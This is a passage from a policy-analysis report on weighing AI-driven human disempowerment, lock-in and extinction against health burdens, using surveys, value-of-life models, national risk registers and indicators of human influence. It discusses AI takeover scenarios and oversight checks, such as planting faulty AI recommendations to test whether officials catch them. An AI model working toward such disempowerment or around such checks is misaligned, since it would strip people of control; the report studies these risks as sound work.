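Even a correct ranking of burdens would not tell a funder which research to support. That also depends on how much of each burden the research would remove:

$$\text{benefit per dollar} = \frac{\text{expected burden} \times \text{share removed}}{\text{cost}}$$

To continue with invented numbers, $100 million might reduce the burden of the disease by 2%, the probability of AI extinction by 0.5% and the probability of disempowerment by 0.1%. With a weight of 1, disempowerment has by far the largest burden of the three, but spending the money on it gains the least:

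| Problem | Expected burden (millions) | Share removed | DALYs averted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment, with a weight of 1 | 123 | 0.1% | 123,000 |
| AI extinction | 41 | 0.5% | 205,000 |
| Existing disease | 30 | 2% | 600,000 |

The break-even weight for funding is therefore different from the one for burden. If *r* is the share of each risk that the same money would remove, research on disempowerment does more good than research on extinction when

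$$w > \frac{p_{\text{extinction}}}{p_{\text{disempowerment}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{extinction}}}{r_{\text{disempowerment}}}$$

With the shares in the table, *w* would have to exceed 1.67. If disempowerment were so neglected that the first $100 million reduced it by 1%, a weight of 0.17 would be enough. Nobody has good estimates of these shares, and they could easily be wrong by more than any of the weights.

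MacAskill qualifies his comparison for the same reason. He thinks improving the future beyond survival is the larger and more neglected problem but probably harder to make progress on, so he judges it roughly comparable in priority to ensuring survival, despite the 36-fold difference in scale. That difference would cancel out if the same effort closed 36 times as large a share of the gap in survival as of the gap in flourishing.

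He also relays an argument from the economist Philip Trammell that preventing extinction may be worth less than it first appears. A world that barely avoids extinction is more likely than most to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so its future will probably be worse than average. If half of the worlds saved from AI extinction later lost control of AI anyway, and disempowerment had a weight of one third, saving them would be worth about a sixth less than the DALY count implied.

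## Ways to set a death-equivalent weight, and their limits

All the death-equivalent weights used so far were invented. Researchers could instead derive one by asking people how bad a loss of control would be, working out what people would pay to avoid it, or comparing it with extinction. Health economists have asked people about illness for decades, and their questions would need only small changes to cover loss of control.

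### Questions that would produce a weight

The time trade-off compares a long life in a bad state with a shorter life in a good one. For disempowerment, an interviewer might say:

> You have 50 healthy years left. In world A, AI systems make every important public decision. They treat you well, but no person or group can ever change what they do. In world B, people govern themselves as they do today. How many years in world B would be as good for you as 50 years in world A?

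If the answer is 45, a year in world A is worth 45/50, or 0.9, of a year in world B. The weight is the missing part:

$$w = 1 - \frac{45}{50} = 0.1$$

That would put disempowerment fourth of five in the invented ranking. An answer of 35 years gives a weight of 0.3, which would put it second. Anyone who would rather die immediately than live in world A assigns a weight above 1.

The respondent dies within 50 years in both worlds, so a self-interested person would give the same answer if people were going to regain control in year 51. The question therefore doesn't measure permanence. Respondents who think about their grandchildren may accept fewer years in world B, but their answers already include some of the harm to later generations. Multiplying a weight based on those answers by the number of future people would count that harm twice.

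The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. Respondents choose between world A for certain and a gamble that gives them world B but carries a chance *q* of immediate death. If the highest risk they would accept is 10%, the weight is 0.1. The weight depends heavily on who dies if the gamble goes wrong. Someone might accept a 10% risk to their own life but only a 1% risk that everyone dies, because extinction would also end humanity's future. The 1% measures how bad they think permanent disempowerment is compared with extinction, and doesn't imply that they value a powerless year at 99% of a free one.

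In a person trade-off, respondents compare programmes that help different numbers of people. If they judge sparing 1,000 people a lifetime without political power to be as good as preventing 100 deaths at the same age, the weight is 100/1,000, or 0.1. But those 1,000 people would live among others who still had power and might restore theirs. If all eight billion people lost control, nobody would be left to do that, so the same weight probably can't be applied to them.

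Someone with consistent preferences might give a weight of 0.1 with every method, but real respondents probably wouldn't. People who care less about distant years more readily give up years at the end of their lives, which raises the weight in a time trade-off. People who dislike gambling with their lives accept only small risks of death, which lowers the weight in a standard gamble.

### What existing surveys can and cannot tell us

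Some surveys have at least asked about AI dystopia and extinction separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 machine-learning researchers and 396 American voters about 18 dangers. In the dystopia scenario, AI displaces the world's governments and imposes a system most people find unacceptable. Both groups rated dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and extinction, as a class, less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical harms. People who gave an AI takeover of government a high impact score also tended to give extinction a high score (correlation 0.73 among the researchers and 0.66 among the voters).

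These scores can't be turned into weights. Respondents rated impact on a slider with five evenly spaced labels, from "negligible" at 0 to "major" at 75 and "catastrophic" at 100. Someone who rated dystopia major and extinction catastrophic would seem to give dystopia 0.75 times the weight of extinction, even if they thought extinction was a thousand times worse. The dystopia question also mentioned extreme poverty and widespread suffering as examples, so it didn't isolate the loss of control.

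Political scientists have come closer to measuring a trade-off, though not one that involves AI. Adserà, Arenas and Boix, in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (2023), showed people in Brazil, France and the United States pairs of imaginary societies and asked them to choose one. The societies differed at random in income, inequality, elections and other features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people would give up free elections only if their own income at least tripled, and public health insurance if it somewhat more than doubled. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* reports similar experiments in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States, in which people consistently prioritized living in a safe country with free elections.

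This method is better than a slider because a respondent has to give something up. It also hides the purpose of the study fairly well, since elections are only one item in a list. But a country without free elections may get them back, and its citizens can sometimes leave, while neither would be possible under permanent disempowerment.

During the Cold War, pollsters asked about something more like a choice between subjugation and death. Time reported that a British Gallup poll during the Berlin crisis asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Of those polled, 31% chose communist rule, 21% preferred nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer. Only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war, so most of those who chose war presumably expected to die in it. If their answers are taken literally, they gave life under communism a weight of more than 1. In a 1961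 US poll, 82% reportedly preferred nuclear war to communism, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit about civil defence.

Neither result should be taken too literally. Time called the British question loaded, and an answer to a pollster in 1961 was partly a declaration of loyalty. Even so, the polls make it hard to assume that everyone's weight lies between 0 and 1. Nearly half of the British sample also refused to make the comparison that a death-equivalent weight requires.

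Some people also refuse to trade when the subject is suffering. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a survey in which Brian Tomasik asked 99 people how many extra happy years would make a minute of extreme suffering worth accepting. About 45% said that no number would. Their implied weight is infinite, which makes the average infinite too. The median is finite, but it would be infinite if another 6% of the sample had refused. The sample is too small to establish what the public thinks, but it shows that averaging people's answers can fail to produce a usable weight.

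### Who answers, and what they imagine

Nobody has lived under permanent AI rule, so respondents have to imagine most of what they are valuing. One may picture a life of comfort and another a prison. A longer description would reduce these differences, but whoever writes it can push the answers up or down. Schubert and colleagues reversed the majority opinion about extinction by describing a wonderful future for the survivors. A weight for disempowerment would probably be at least as easy to influence, because people have fewer settled opinions about disempowerment.

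Another difficulty is that people adapt to their circumstances. Members of the public often think an illness is worse than patients do, and people who had grown up under AI rule might mind it less than those who fear it. A low weight from them could mean that the loss was small, or that they had never known anything better. If the AI systems had also shaped their education and entertainment, their answers would be poor evidence for either conclusion. Comparing countries might show how much political experience affects the answers. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) extended their experiment to eight countries, including Singapore and urban China, in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*.

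Most of the people affected by a permanent loss of control can't answer at all, because they have not been born. Over 500 years with a stable population, people now alive account for only a tenth of the years lived. Suppose they have an average weight of 0.2. If later generations would have a weight of 0.05, the average over the whole period is

$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.065$$

If later generations would have a weight of 0.6, the average is 0.56. A perfect survey of everyone on Earth could not distinguish between these cases.

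### Extinction as a benchmark

One could skip the surveys and use extinction as the yardstick, as Greaves does in defining existential catastrophe. If disempowerment is about as bad as extinction, it seems natural to give it a weight close to 1. In the notation used earlier for the value of the future, with *D* for disempowerment and *X* for extinction, the weight would be

$$w_X = \frac{E[V] - E_D[V]}{E[V] - E_X[V]}$$

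If the future is worth 100 as things stand, 40 after disempowerment and 0 after extinction, the weight is 0.6.

This method only reports a judgement that someone has already made. The value of 40 for a disempowered future comes from that judgement, not from the definition, and a person who thinks it is worth 90 will get 0.1. The result is also a share of humanity's whole future, so it can't be applied to the years of people now alive without further argument. For example, a future might lose 60% of its value mainly because it contains too few people, even though everyone in it has an excellent life.

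The benchmark works even less well for people who doubt that extinction would be very bad. Greaves assumes for simplicity that it would be, and accepts that her definitions pick out very bad events only if this is true. Suppose someone thinks the future is worth only 5 units more than extinction, because its happiness barely outweighs its suffering. An event that removed 4 of those units would have a weight of 0.8, even though very little was lost. If the future is worth exactly as much as extinction, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

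A percentage threshold gives an even worse result if someone expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness. Suppose they value the future at −10 and extinction at 0. With a threshold of 90%, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than 0.9 × (−10), or −9. An event that improved the future from −10 to −5 would cause a "loss" of −5, which is greater than −9, so the improvement would count as an existential catastrophe.

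Some people outside philosophy also hold such views. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, 22% did not say that it would. People who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. So two people who agree completely about life under AI rule could still give it different weights because they disagree about how bad extinction would be.

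Greaves thinks the right substitute for this benchmark depends on why people reject it. Those who reject it because humans do so much harm to animals, for instance, could measure catastrophes against the value of human lives alone. But that won't help someone who rejects it because they don't think it matters whether future people exist.

### What people pay to avoid death

Governments already compare deaths with other losses using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Andrew Leigh explained in his lecture on extinction (text on the Australian Treasury's website) that this is a way to value small reductions in risk and does not put a price on any particular person.

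Jones uses this figure to estimate how much to spend on preventing extinction by AI. The best share of GDP, *s*, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \frac{\text{value of remaining life}}{\text{yearly consumption}}$$

Here δ is the probability of extinction, and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

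The full model gives larger figures. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions, in which the best level of spending averaged a little over 8% of GDP. Leigh's lecture mistakenly gives this average as the baseline. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%, where the risk was very small or the money achieved too little.

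If Jones includes one future generation as large as the present population, the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. Under the model, even someone who cares only about living people has strong reasons to spend money on AI safety. How much to spend is much less certain, because nobody knows how well the spending would work. Jones also compares the problem to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but concedes there is little reason to think that amount was optimal.

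The model does not represent outcomes in which people survive but lose control. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the two worst cases Jones has in mind: someone uses AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or a superintelligent AI wipes humanity out. In the model, people who escape extinction receive the full value of their remaining lives, which depends only on how much they consume, so a rich but powerless population would count as a complete success.

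It is easy to add disempowerment to the sum. If it has a probability κ, the risk that matters becomes δ + *w*κ. With a 1% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of disempowerment, the amount each person would pay to remove both is

$$\$10 \text{ million} \times (0.01 + 0.03w) = \$100{,}000 + \$300{,}000w$$

A weight of 0 gives Jones's figure of $100,000, and a weight of 1 gives $400,000. We can use the value of a statistical life to convert a weight into dollars, but not to set the weight.

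### A weight from incomes

The experiments on democracy can roughly fill this gap. If people would give up free elections only for three times their income, losing elections is at least as bad for them as tripling their income is good. Jones values a middle-aged American's remaining 40 years of life at 180 years of consumption, so each year of life is worth 180/40 = 4.5 years of consumption. Dividing the benefit of a tripled income by 4.5 gives a weight for the loss of elections.

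That benefit depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer:

| Assumption about extra money | Benefit of tripled income, in years of present consumption | Weight | Place in the invented ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar is worth the same | 2 | 0.44 | 1st |
| Each doubling of income is worth the same | 1.10 | 0.24 | Level with the disease for 2nd |
| Jones's assumption, under which money loses value faster | 0.67 | 0.15 | 4th |

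The assumption that every dollar is worth the same is hard to believe, since $1,000 means far more to a poor person than to a rich one. The other two weights are more plausible, and both are below the 0.33 at which disempowerment ties with AI extinction. They are probably underestimates for this purpose, because respondents wanted *at least* three times their income and were giving up elections in only one country, perhaps temporarily. However, respondents were choosing between imaginary societies that they would not have to live in. The calculation also combines an American value of life with answers from three countries.

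Under Jones's assumption, even an infinite income is worth only one extra year of present consumption, so no amount of money can make up for a loss with a weight above 1/4.5, or about 0.22. Someone who gives losing control a weight of 0.3, less than a third as bad as death, would turn down every offer. That refusal would be consistent with their view, though economists sometimes discard such answers as protests.

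### Models that compare every cause

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, published a cross-cause model that expresses the benefits of work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in DALYs. Users can change the assumptions and see how each project's cost-effectiveness changes.

Because the unit is the DALY, someone must choose a weight before such a model can include a future in which everyone survives in good health but without control. The model is therefore more useful for testing a weight than for finding one. It also shows how many other moral choices affect the result. In related work, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities found that attitudes to risk can reverse the ranking of causes. Donors who want to avoid the worst outcomes have more reason to fund existential risk work, while those who are averse to achieving nothing have less.

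In the invented funding example, spending $100 million on extinction research averted 205,000 expected DALYs a year, compared with 600,000 for the disease. The extinction figure comes from a 1 in 2 million chance of saving everyone. Two donors who agree with every factual estimate in the model could still value the research very differently. A donor who ignores chances that small would value it at zero, while one who counts everyone who could live in the next 500 years would value it at about 2 million DALYs and fund it ahead of the disease.

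### Whether there is a common unit at all

Some philosophers would say that the search for a weight is misguided because freedom and life have no common measure. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A small improvement to one option can reveal such cases. Someone may be unable to choose between a world where a tenth of humanity dies but people keep control and a world where nobody dies but everyone loses control. Reducing the deaths from 10% to 9.9% would save about eight million people, yet the person may still be unable to choose. If the two worlds had been equally good, that improvement should have settled the choice in favor of the first.

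No single weight can represent this person's view. A weight of 0.1 makes the original worlds equal and the improved one better, while any other weight implies that one of the original worlds was already better before the improvement.

Raz also argues that being unwilling to trade something can be part of valuing it. Someone who would sell a friendship doesn't really understand friendship. The same might be said of a citizen who said what they would accept in exchange for self-government. If so, the people who refused to answer the pollsters understood the question. But governments accept some loss of liberty to save lives whenever they impose a quarantine, and few people think this shows that they misunderstand liberty.

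The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options can be compared even without a common unit. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than a talentless painter, so it must be possible to compare composers with painters. It is harder to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was greater. Chang thinks that in such cases the two can be "on a par", which is different from being equal.

Chang's view fits disempowerment fairly well. Nearly everyone would accept a day of AI rule to prevent a billion deaths, and hardly anyone would accept a permanent world dictatorship to prevent a single death. The comparison is hard only between these extremes. This supports using a range of weights and admitting that, within that range, some pairs of outcomes have no definite order.

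Every budget implies a weight in a weak sense, but the funder may not have chosen it. In the funding example, choosing extinction research over disempowerment research could imply a weight below 1.67 or below 0.17, depending on how much of the disempowerment risk the money would have removed. A funder who never estimated that share did not have either number in mind. Different budgets can also imply conflicting weights, and a weight inferred from a past decision is not evidence that the decision was right.

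The critic has a point about tables of expected burden. Leaving disempowerment out of a table because it is incommensurable with death effectively gives it a weight of zero, which Raz's argument doesn't support. It is more honest to state a range of weights than to assign zero by default.

### When a range of weights is enough

A range of weights settles a comparison if the whole range lies on one side of the break-even weight. If a committee considers any weight from 0.25 to 0.6 reasonable, it can rank disempowerment above both the pandemic and the disease in the invented ranking, because disempowerment overtakes them at 0.17 and 0.24 respectively. It can also reject the invented research that made AI more obedient, because that research did more harm than good at any weight above 0.2. Paying for a better survey would not change these conclusions.

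The same range doesn't determine whether disempowerment ranks above AI extinction, because the break-even weight of 0.33 falls inside it. Better estimates of probability might help more than better estimates of the weight. If disempowerment were more than four times as likely as extinction, the break-even weight would drop below 0.25 and disempowerment would rank first throughout the range. If it were less than about 1.7 times as likely, the break-even weight would rise above 0.6 and extinction would rank first. Between those ratios, the committee can't rank the two outcomes, and a table that ranked them would be misleading.

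Where disempowerment ranks depends on whose weights the committee accepts. Someone who thinks contented people lose nothing under AI rule gives it a weight of 0, while people who preferred nuclear war to communism gave communist rule a weight above 1. If the committee accepts a range that includes both, disempowerment could rank anywhere from last to first. The committee can use surveys to learn how many people hold each view, but it still has to decide whether to take the median, exclude the extremes or give more say to those who would live longest with the result.

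## Measures that report these outcomes directly

If a committee can't agree how many deaths another loss is equivalent to, it can still report deaths and list the other losses beside them in their own units. Governments already do something like this when they compare floods, pandemics and cyber-attacks. The Netherlands, for example, scores damage to democracy alongside deaths.

### National risk assessments

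The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists the most serious emergencies the country might face. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate how likely it is over the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks. They then score its impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method for health threats, and it also counts effects on the economy and wider society as part of the impact.

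The Dutch system has 18 criteria, each with five classes from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). The scoring guide is *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research institutes and intelligence services. The Dutch government (2026) confirmed in June that the national risk analysis remains part of its security framework.

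| Class | Deaths, UK | Deaths, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | 1–8 | Under 10 |
| 2 or B | 9–40 | 10–100 |
| 3 or C | 41–200 | 100–1,000 |
| 4 or D | 201–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| 5 or E | Over 1,000 | Over 10,000 |

Both scales reach their top score at tolls far below those considered in this report. A disaster that kills 1,001 people in Britain gets the same score for deaths as one that kills the whole population. This hardly matters for planning hospital beds, but it makes the scales useless for comparing a severe flood with human extinction.

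The Dutch criterion for damage to the democratic order is more useful here. Analysts judge whether lasting damage is absent, limited or considerable in each of five areas: political representation, public administration, policing and public order, independent courts, and constitutional rights. Even if nobody dies, a scenario scores D if damage to political representation, public administration and the courts is considerable, and E if damage to policing and public order is considerable too.

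Slow erosion can also score highly. Limited damage to all five gives a C, or a D if it lasts more than six months. But the guide's examples mostly involve intimidation, corruption, violence and loss of public trust. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, parliament might meet as usual and pass whatever laws its AI advisers recommended, and an analyst could reasonably find no damage.

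The criterion also cannot identify lock-in, because it gives damage that lasts seven months the same score as damage that lasts forever. The Dutch criterion for nature does slightly better, because it treats damage lasting more than ten years as permanent and usually raises its score by one class.

A separate column for reversibility would help. Chin describes AI risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it spreads to bystanders, but none measures reversibility. Some of the schemes he draws on do include it. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists difficulty of reversal among the features that help identify systemic risks.

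### Exchange rates hidden in the classes

When every criterion uses the same five-class scale, readers can easily treat the classes as equivalent. The Dutch system sets the boundaries for economic cost at €50 million, €500 million, €5 billion and €50 billion. Treating an E for cost as equal to an E for deaths equates €50 billion with 10,000 deaths, or €5 million per death. The other three boundaries give the same rate.

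Such rates can differ widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. If those two thresholds are equally bad, one death is equivalent to $100,000 in losses, a hundredth of the $10 million that Jones uses.

The same reasoning gives a death-equivalent weight for the loss of democracy. If a year without any working democratic institutions in the Netherlands is as bad as 10,000 deaths, the threshold for class E, then at 50 lost years per death it equals 500,000 lost years. Dividing these among about 18 million people gives a weight of about 0.03. But ten years without democracy also scores E, and the same calculation would give each of those years a weight of only 0.003. These weights are minimums because class E has no upper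 limit. The Dutch analysts may never have intended the comparison, but anyone who adds up the classes is using some such weight.

### How governments combine the scores

British officials combine the seven scores into a single impact score and plot it against likelihood. The public documents don't give a formula. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says only that the most severe consequences drive the result. The Dutch analysis, *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid*, also includes a risk diagram, and showing a scenario as one point on such a diagram requires combining its 18 scores.

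The rule for combining scores greatly affects how outcomes that are terrible in only one way are ranked. Suppose a scenario scores 5 for damage to democracy and 0 on the other 17 criteria. If the overall score is the highest of the 18, the scenario gets 5 and ranks with the worst disasters, but if it is the average, the scenario gets 0.28 and ranks near the bottom.

Scores can also change greatly when officials learn more. The 2025 register gave the failure of water infrastructure an overall impact score of 1. The July 2026 edition gives it a 5, because further analysis found much worse effects on essential services. The new edition also adds a cyber-attack on the water supply, rated "moderate", which Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* explains as up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. If experts can misjudge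 the impact of a water system failure by four classes, their scores for a loss of human control should have very wide margins of error.

The 2026 register also has a new entry on threats to democracy and interference in it, but the entry does not add a dimension of impact. None of the seven dimensions, as the 2025 edition describes them, covers who governs the country or whether citizens can remove their government, so officials have to score an attack on democracy by its effects on matters such as public outrage, government services and policing.

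### Why AI has no score in Britain

The UK government puts AI in a separate category of "chronic" risks, which do their damage gradually over many years. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of them. It gives no impact scores, on the grounds that estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are widespread and have no clear end. Instead, it uses workshops and scenarios, and maps how each risk might make others worse.

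That reasoning fits gradual disempowerment well, but the entry on AI doesn't mention a loss of human control. It covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyber-attacks, bioweapons, unemployment and an arms race between countries. It does describe some early steps that Kulveit and colleagues worry about: a few large companies could gain more power, and governments could collect less income tax as fewer people work.

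Leaving out scores avoids false precision but makes AI hard to compare with the risks in the main register. A minister with both documents can see that a pandemic has an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25%, but sees only a list of concerns for AI. Officials who update the main register must also show how chronic risks such as AI affect sudden emergencies. They will therefore score an AI-assisted cyber-attack but may never score a slow transfer of decisions to machines.

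### RAND's assessment for the US government

A 2022 US law required the government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and the research organisation RAND published the result in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and rapid and severe climate change.

RAND's researchers considered the stability of societies and ecosystems as well as deaths. They thought AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, make other catastrophes worse, and possibly disempower people. But they did not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Scientists can use craters and layers of volcanic ash to help estimate how often large impacts and eruptions happen, but there is no similar record for AI takeovers.

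Adding a column for social instability allows disempowerment to be recorded, but instability may be the wrong thing to measure. A permanent dictatorship may be the most stable society in history, so of the four outcomes, lock-in is the most likely to look like an improvement in such a column.

### Multi-criteria analysis

In multi-criteria analysis, analysts score each option on several criteria, weight the criteria and add up the weighted scores. National risk assessments are an informal version of this. Suppose a funder scores three programmes on deaths, human control and extreme suffering. On each criterion, a score of 0 means the programme has no effect. A score of 100 means the best result any of the three achieves for deaths and human control, but complete removal of the risk for extreme suffering.

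| Programme | Deaths prevented | Human control protected | Extreme suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defences | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Stopping AI from seizing power | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | 10 | 100 | 40 |

Three sets of weights produce three different winners:

| Weights (deaths, control, suffering) | Pandemic defences | Stopping AI seizures | Preventing coups |
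|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | **61** | 60 | 40 |
| 45%, 40%, 15% | 46.5 | **59.5** | 50.5 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 32 | 59 | **61** |

These percentages look easier to choose than a death-equivalent weight, but each set implies one. If 100 points for deaths means 200,000 life-years saved, and 100 points for control means a million person-years of self-government protected, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{weight on control}}{\text{weight on deaths}} \times \frac{200{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

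The first set of percentages gives a weight of 0.1, the second about 0.18 and the third about 0.33. Equal percentages for deaths and control imply a weight of 0.2, so they aren't neutral either. The weight also depends on which programmes are in the table. If someone added a programme that protected two million person-years of self-government, 100 points would mean two million person-years, and the same percentages would imply half the weight.

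The table of scores is useful even before anyone chooses weights. A funder could immediately reject a fourth programme that scored 50, 60 and 20, because it would be worse than stopping AI seizures on every criterion. The table also shows what the funder gives up with each choice, such as the fact that pandemic defences do nothing for human control, which a total of 61 doesn't show.

### Deliberative risk ranking

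Panels can also rank risks without calculating a total. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Keith Florig, Granger Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, published a method for this in 2001. Analysts write a short summary of each risk using the same set of attributes, including expected deaths, illness and injury, the largest number of people who could die at once, how long the harm takes to appear, and how well scientists understand the risk. Participants rank the risks alone, discuss them in a group, agree on a joint ranking, and rank them alone again.

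Participants also say how much each attribute matters to them. The researchers use those answers to calculate a second ranking, which participants can compare with the one they made by judgement. A large difference may mean that a participant overlooked an attribute, or that the list left out something they care about.

The team tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to children at an imaginary middle school. The rankings by judgement and by calculation were reasonably consistent. Different people and groups produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Agreement was lower for one set of risks, which the researchers called "high-variance".

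This suggests that a panel might agree on a ranking without first agreeing on a weight, but I expect less agreement about AI than about school safety. People with different priorities tend to agree when a risk is bad in several ways at once, and a school hazard that kills more children will often injure more of them too. Scores for AI outcomes conflict much more sharply, since disempowerment might score zero for deaths and worst of all for loss of control. Participants also know what a bus crash is like, whereas a panel on AI would depend heavily on whoever wrote the summaries.

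### Wellbeing-adjusted life years

Like the DALY, the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a single number, but it measures wellbeing rather than health. One WELLBY is usually one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. British Treasury guidance from 2021 values it at about £13,000.

Life satisfaction reflects much that health scores miss. According to *Health and happiness research topics*, the newer version of the EQ-5D health questionnaire explains only about a quarter of the variation in people's wellbeing scores. If disempowerment made eight billion healthy people one point less satisfied, the annual loss would be 8 billion WELLBYs but zero DALYs.

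Comparing that loss with death also requires choosing a neutral level, the satisfaction at which being alive is no better than being dead. Suppose the average person reports 5.5. If the neutral level is 0, death removes 5.5 WELLBYs for each year of life lost, and a one-point loss has a death-equivalent weight of 1/5.5, or 0.18. If the neutral level is 2, death removes 3.5 WELLBYs per year, and the weight rises to 0.29. Raising the neutral level from 0 to 2 moves disempowerment from third to second in the invented ranking of five problems.

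The neutral level also determines how bad suffering can be, because even a person in agony can't report a score below 0. With a neutral level of 0, nobody can be worse off than dead, which is the same limit the DALY has. With a neutral level of 2, a person at the bottom of the scale loses 5.5 points a year compared with the average, while a person who dies loses 3.5. That corresponds to a disability weight of 1.57, about the same as the worst state in the new UK value set for the EQ-5D.

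The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that health services should measure health itself, partly because the same illness affects different people's wellbeing differently. One person's wellbeing rating of 5 also may not mean the same as another's, and people who adapt to life without power may report no loss.

The E-QALY project is trying to broaden the QALY instead, and includes "control and coping" among its seven areas of life. This might record that people feel powerless in their own lives, but not that they have lost the power to change their government. Animals and people who are never born can't answer any questionnaire. A yearly WELLBY total has the same problem with lock-in as a yearly DALY total, unless someone decides how many future years to include.

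### The share of future value lost

The fraction of the expected value of humanity's future that an event would destroy is the only measure here that covers all four outcomes in a single number. Greaves uses it to define existential catastrophe, and Ord's model of humanity's trajectory works similarly. The measure can include permanent dictatorship, animals and digital minds, and on the total view it includes people who are never born.

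To rank events by expected loss, one multiplies this share by each event's probability. In the invented ranking, AI extinction had a yearly probability of 0.01% and disempowerment 0.03%. If disempowerment would destroy 60% of the future's value, its expected loss is 0.03% × 60% = 0.018% a year, compared with 0.01% for extinction. If the pandemic, with a probability of 0.1%, would destroy only a thousandth of the future's value because humanity would recover, its expected loss is 0.0001%. Extinction was twice as large a problem as the pandemic in DALYs, and it is 100 times as large on this measure.

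Such a scale would be hard for a health ministry to use because it neglects present deaths, roughly as DALYs neglect the long term. A disease that kills half a million people a year might score close to zero because it barely changes the long-term future.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe how much value the future would otherwise have had, whereas statisticians can count deaths and forecasters can find out whether a government fell. Forecasters therefore can't learn from their mistakes, and an organisation that wants its own cause to rank first can choose a convenient number that events will never refute.

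### Indicators of human influence

Signs of loss of control can appear before it is complete, and some of them can be measured every year. Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how disempowered people are, and their account of how people could lose influence suggests several things to track.

Economic measures could include the share of output that goes to workers and the share that consumers spend. Total output would be a poor guide, because it could grow quickly, Kulveit and colleagues think, while almost all economic activity came to serve AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure for calculations no human understands. The consumer share might also remain high if everyone lived on a government income, even though the government could stop the payments. The proportion of hiring, purchasing and investment decisions that companies make without human approval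 would be a more direct indicator.

To measure people's influence over the state, one could track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, since governments that need less from their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. Existing measures of democracy also help. The V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions, reported in 2025 that the world had 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, and that 72% of people lived in autocracies. However, these ratings are a poor measure of AI's influence, since a country where people voted freely but AI made the important decisions might keep a high score.

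Governments could test whether officials check an AI's recommendations by planting bad ones among them and recording how many the officials catch. Some airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, inserting images of fake weapons into the scans to see whether staff notice. Counting the humans who approve decisions would not be enough, because an official may approve everything. A low rejection rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking.

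They could also test whether people can take back control. Suppose that each year 200 public agencies had to run for a week without their AI systems, and that 150 managed it in the first year and 90 in the third. The success rate would have fallen from 75% to 45%, an early sign that disempowerment was becoming harder to reverse. The tests would cost money and disrupt services, but organizations already accept both for fire drills.

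None of these numbers measures how bad a loss of influence would be. They can also give late or false warnings. Wages may rise until automation is almost complete, and a rapid coup could happen between two annual reports. A fall in wages' share of income might only mean that more people own stock. Officials who know that their bonuses depend on catching planted errors may look for those and neglect the rest of their work.

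### How each method handles the four outcomes

| Method | Loss of control | Lock-in | Extreme suffering | Never-born people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk register | Only through its effects on services, security and so on | No score for permanence | Counts casualties, mainly in the UK | No |
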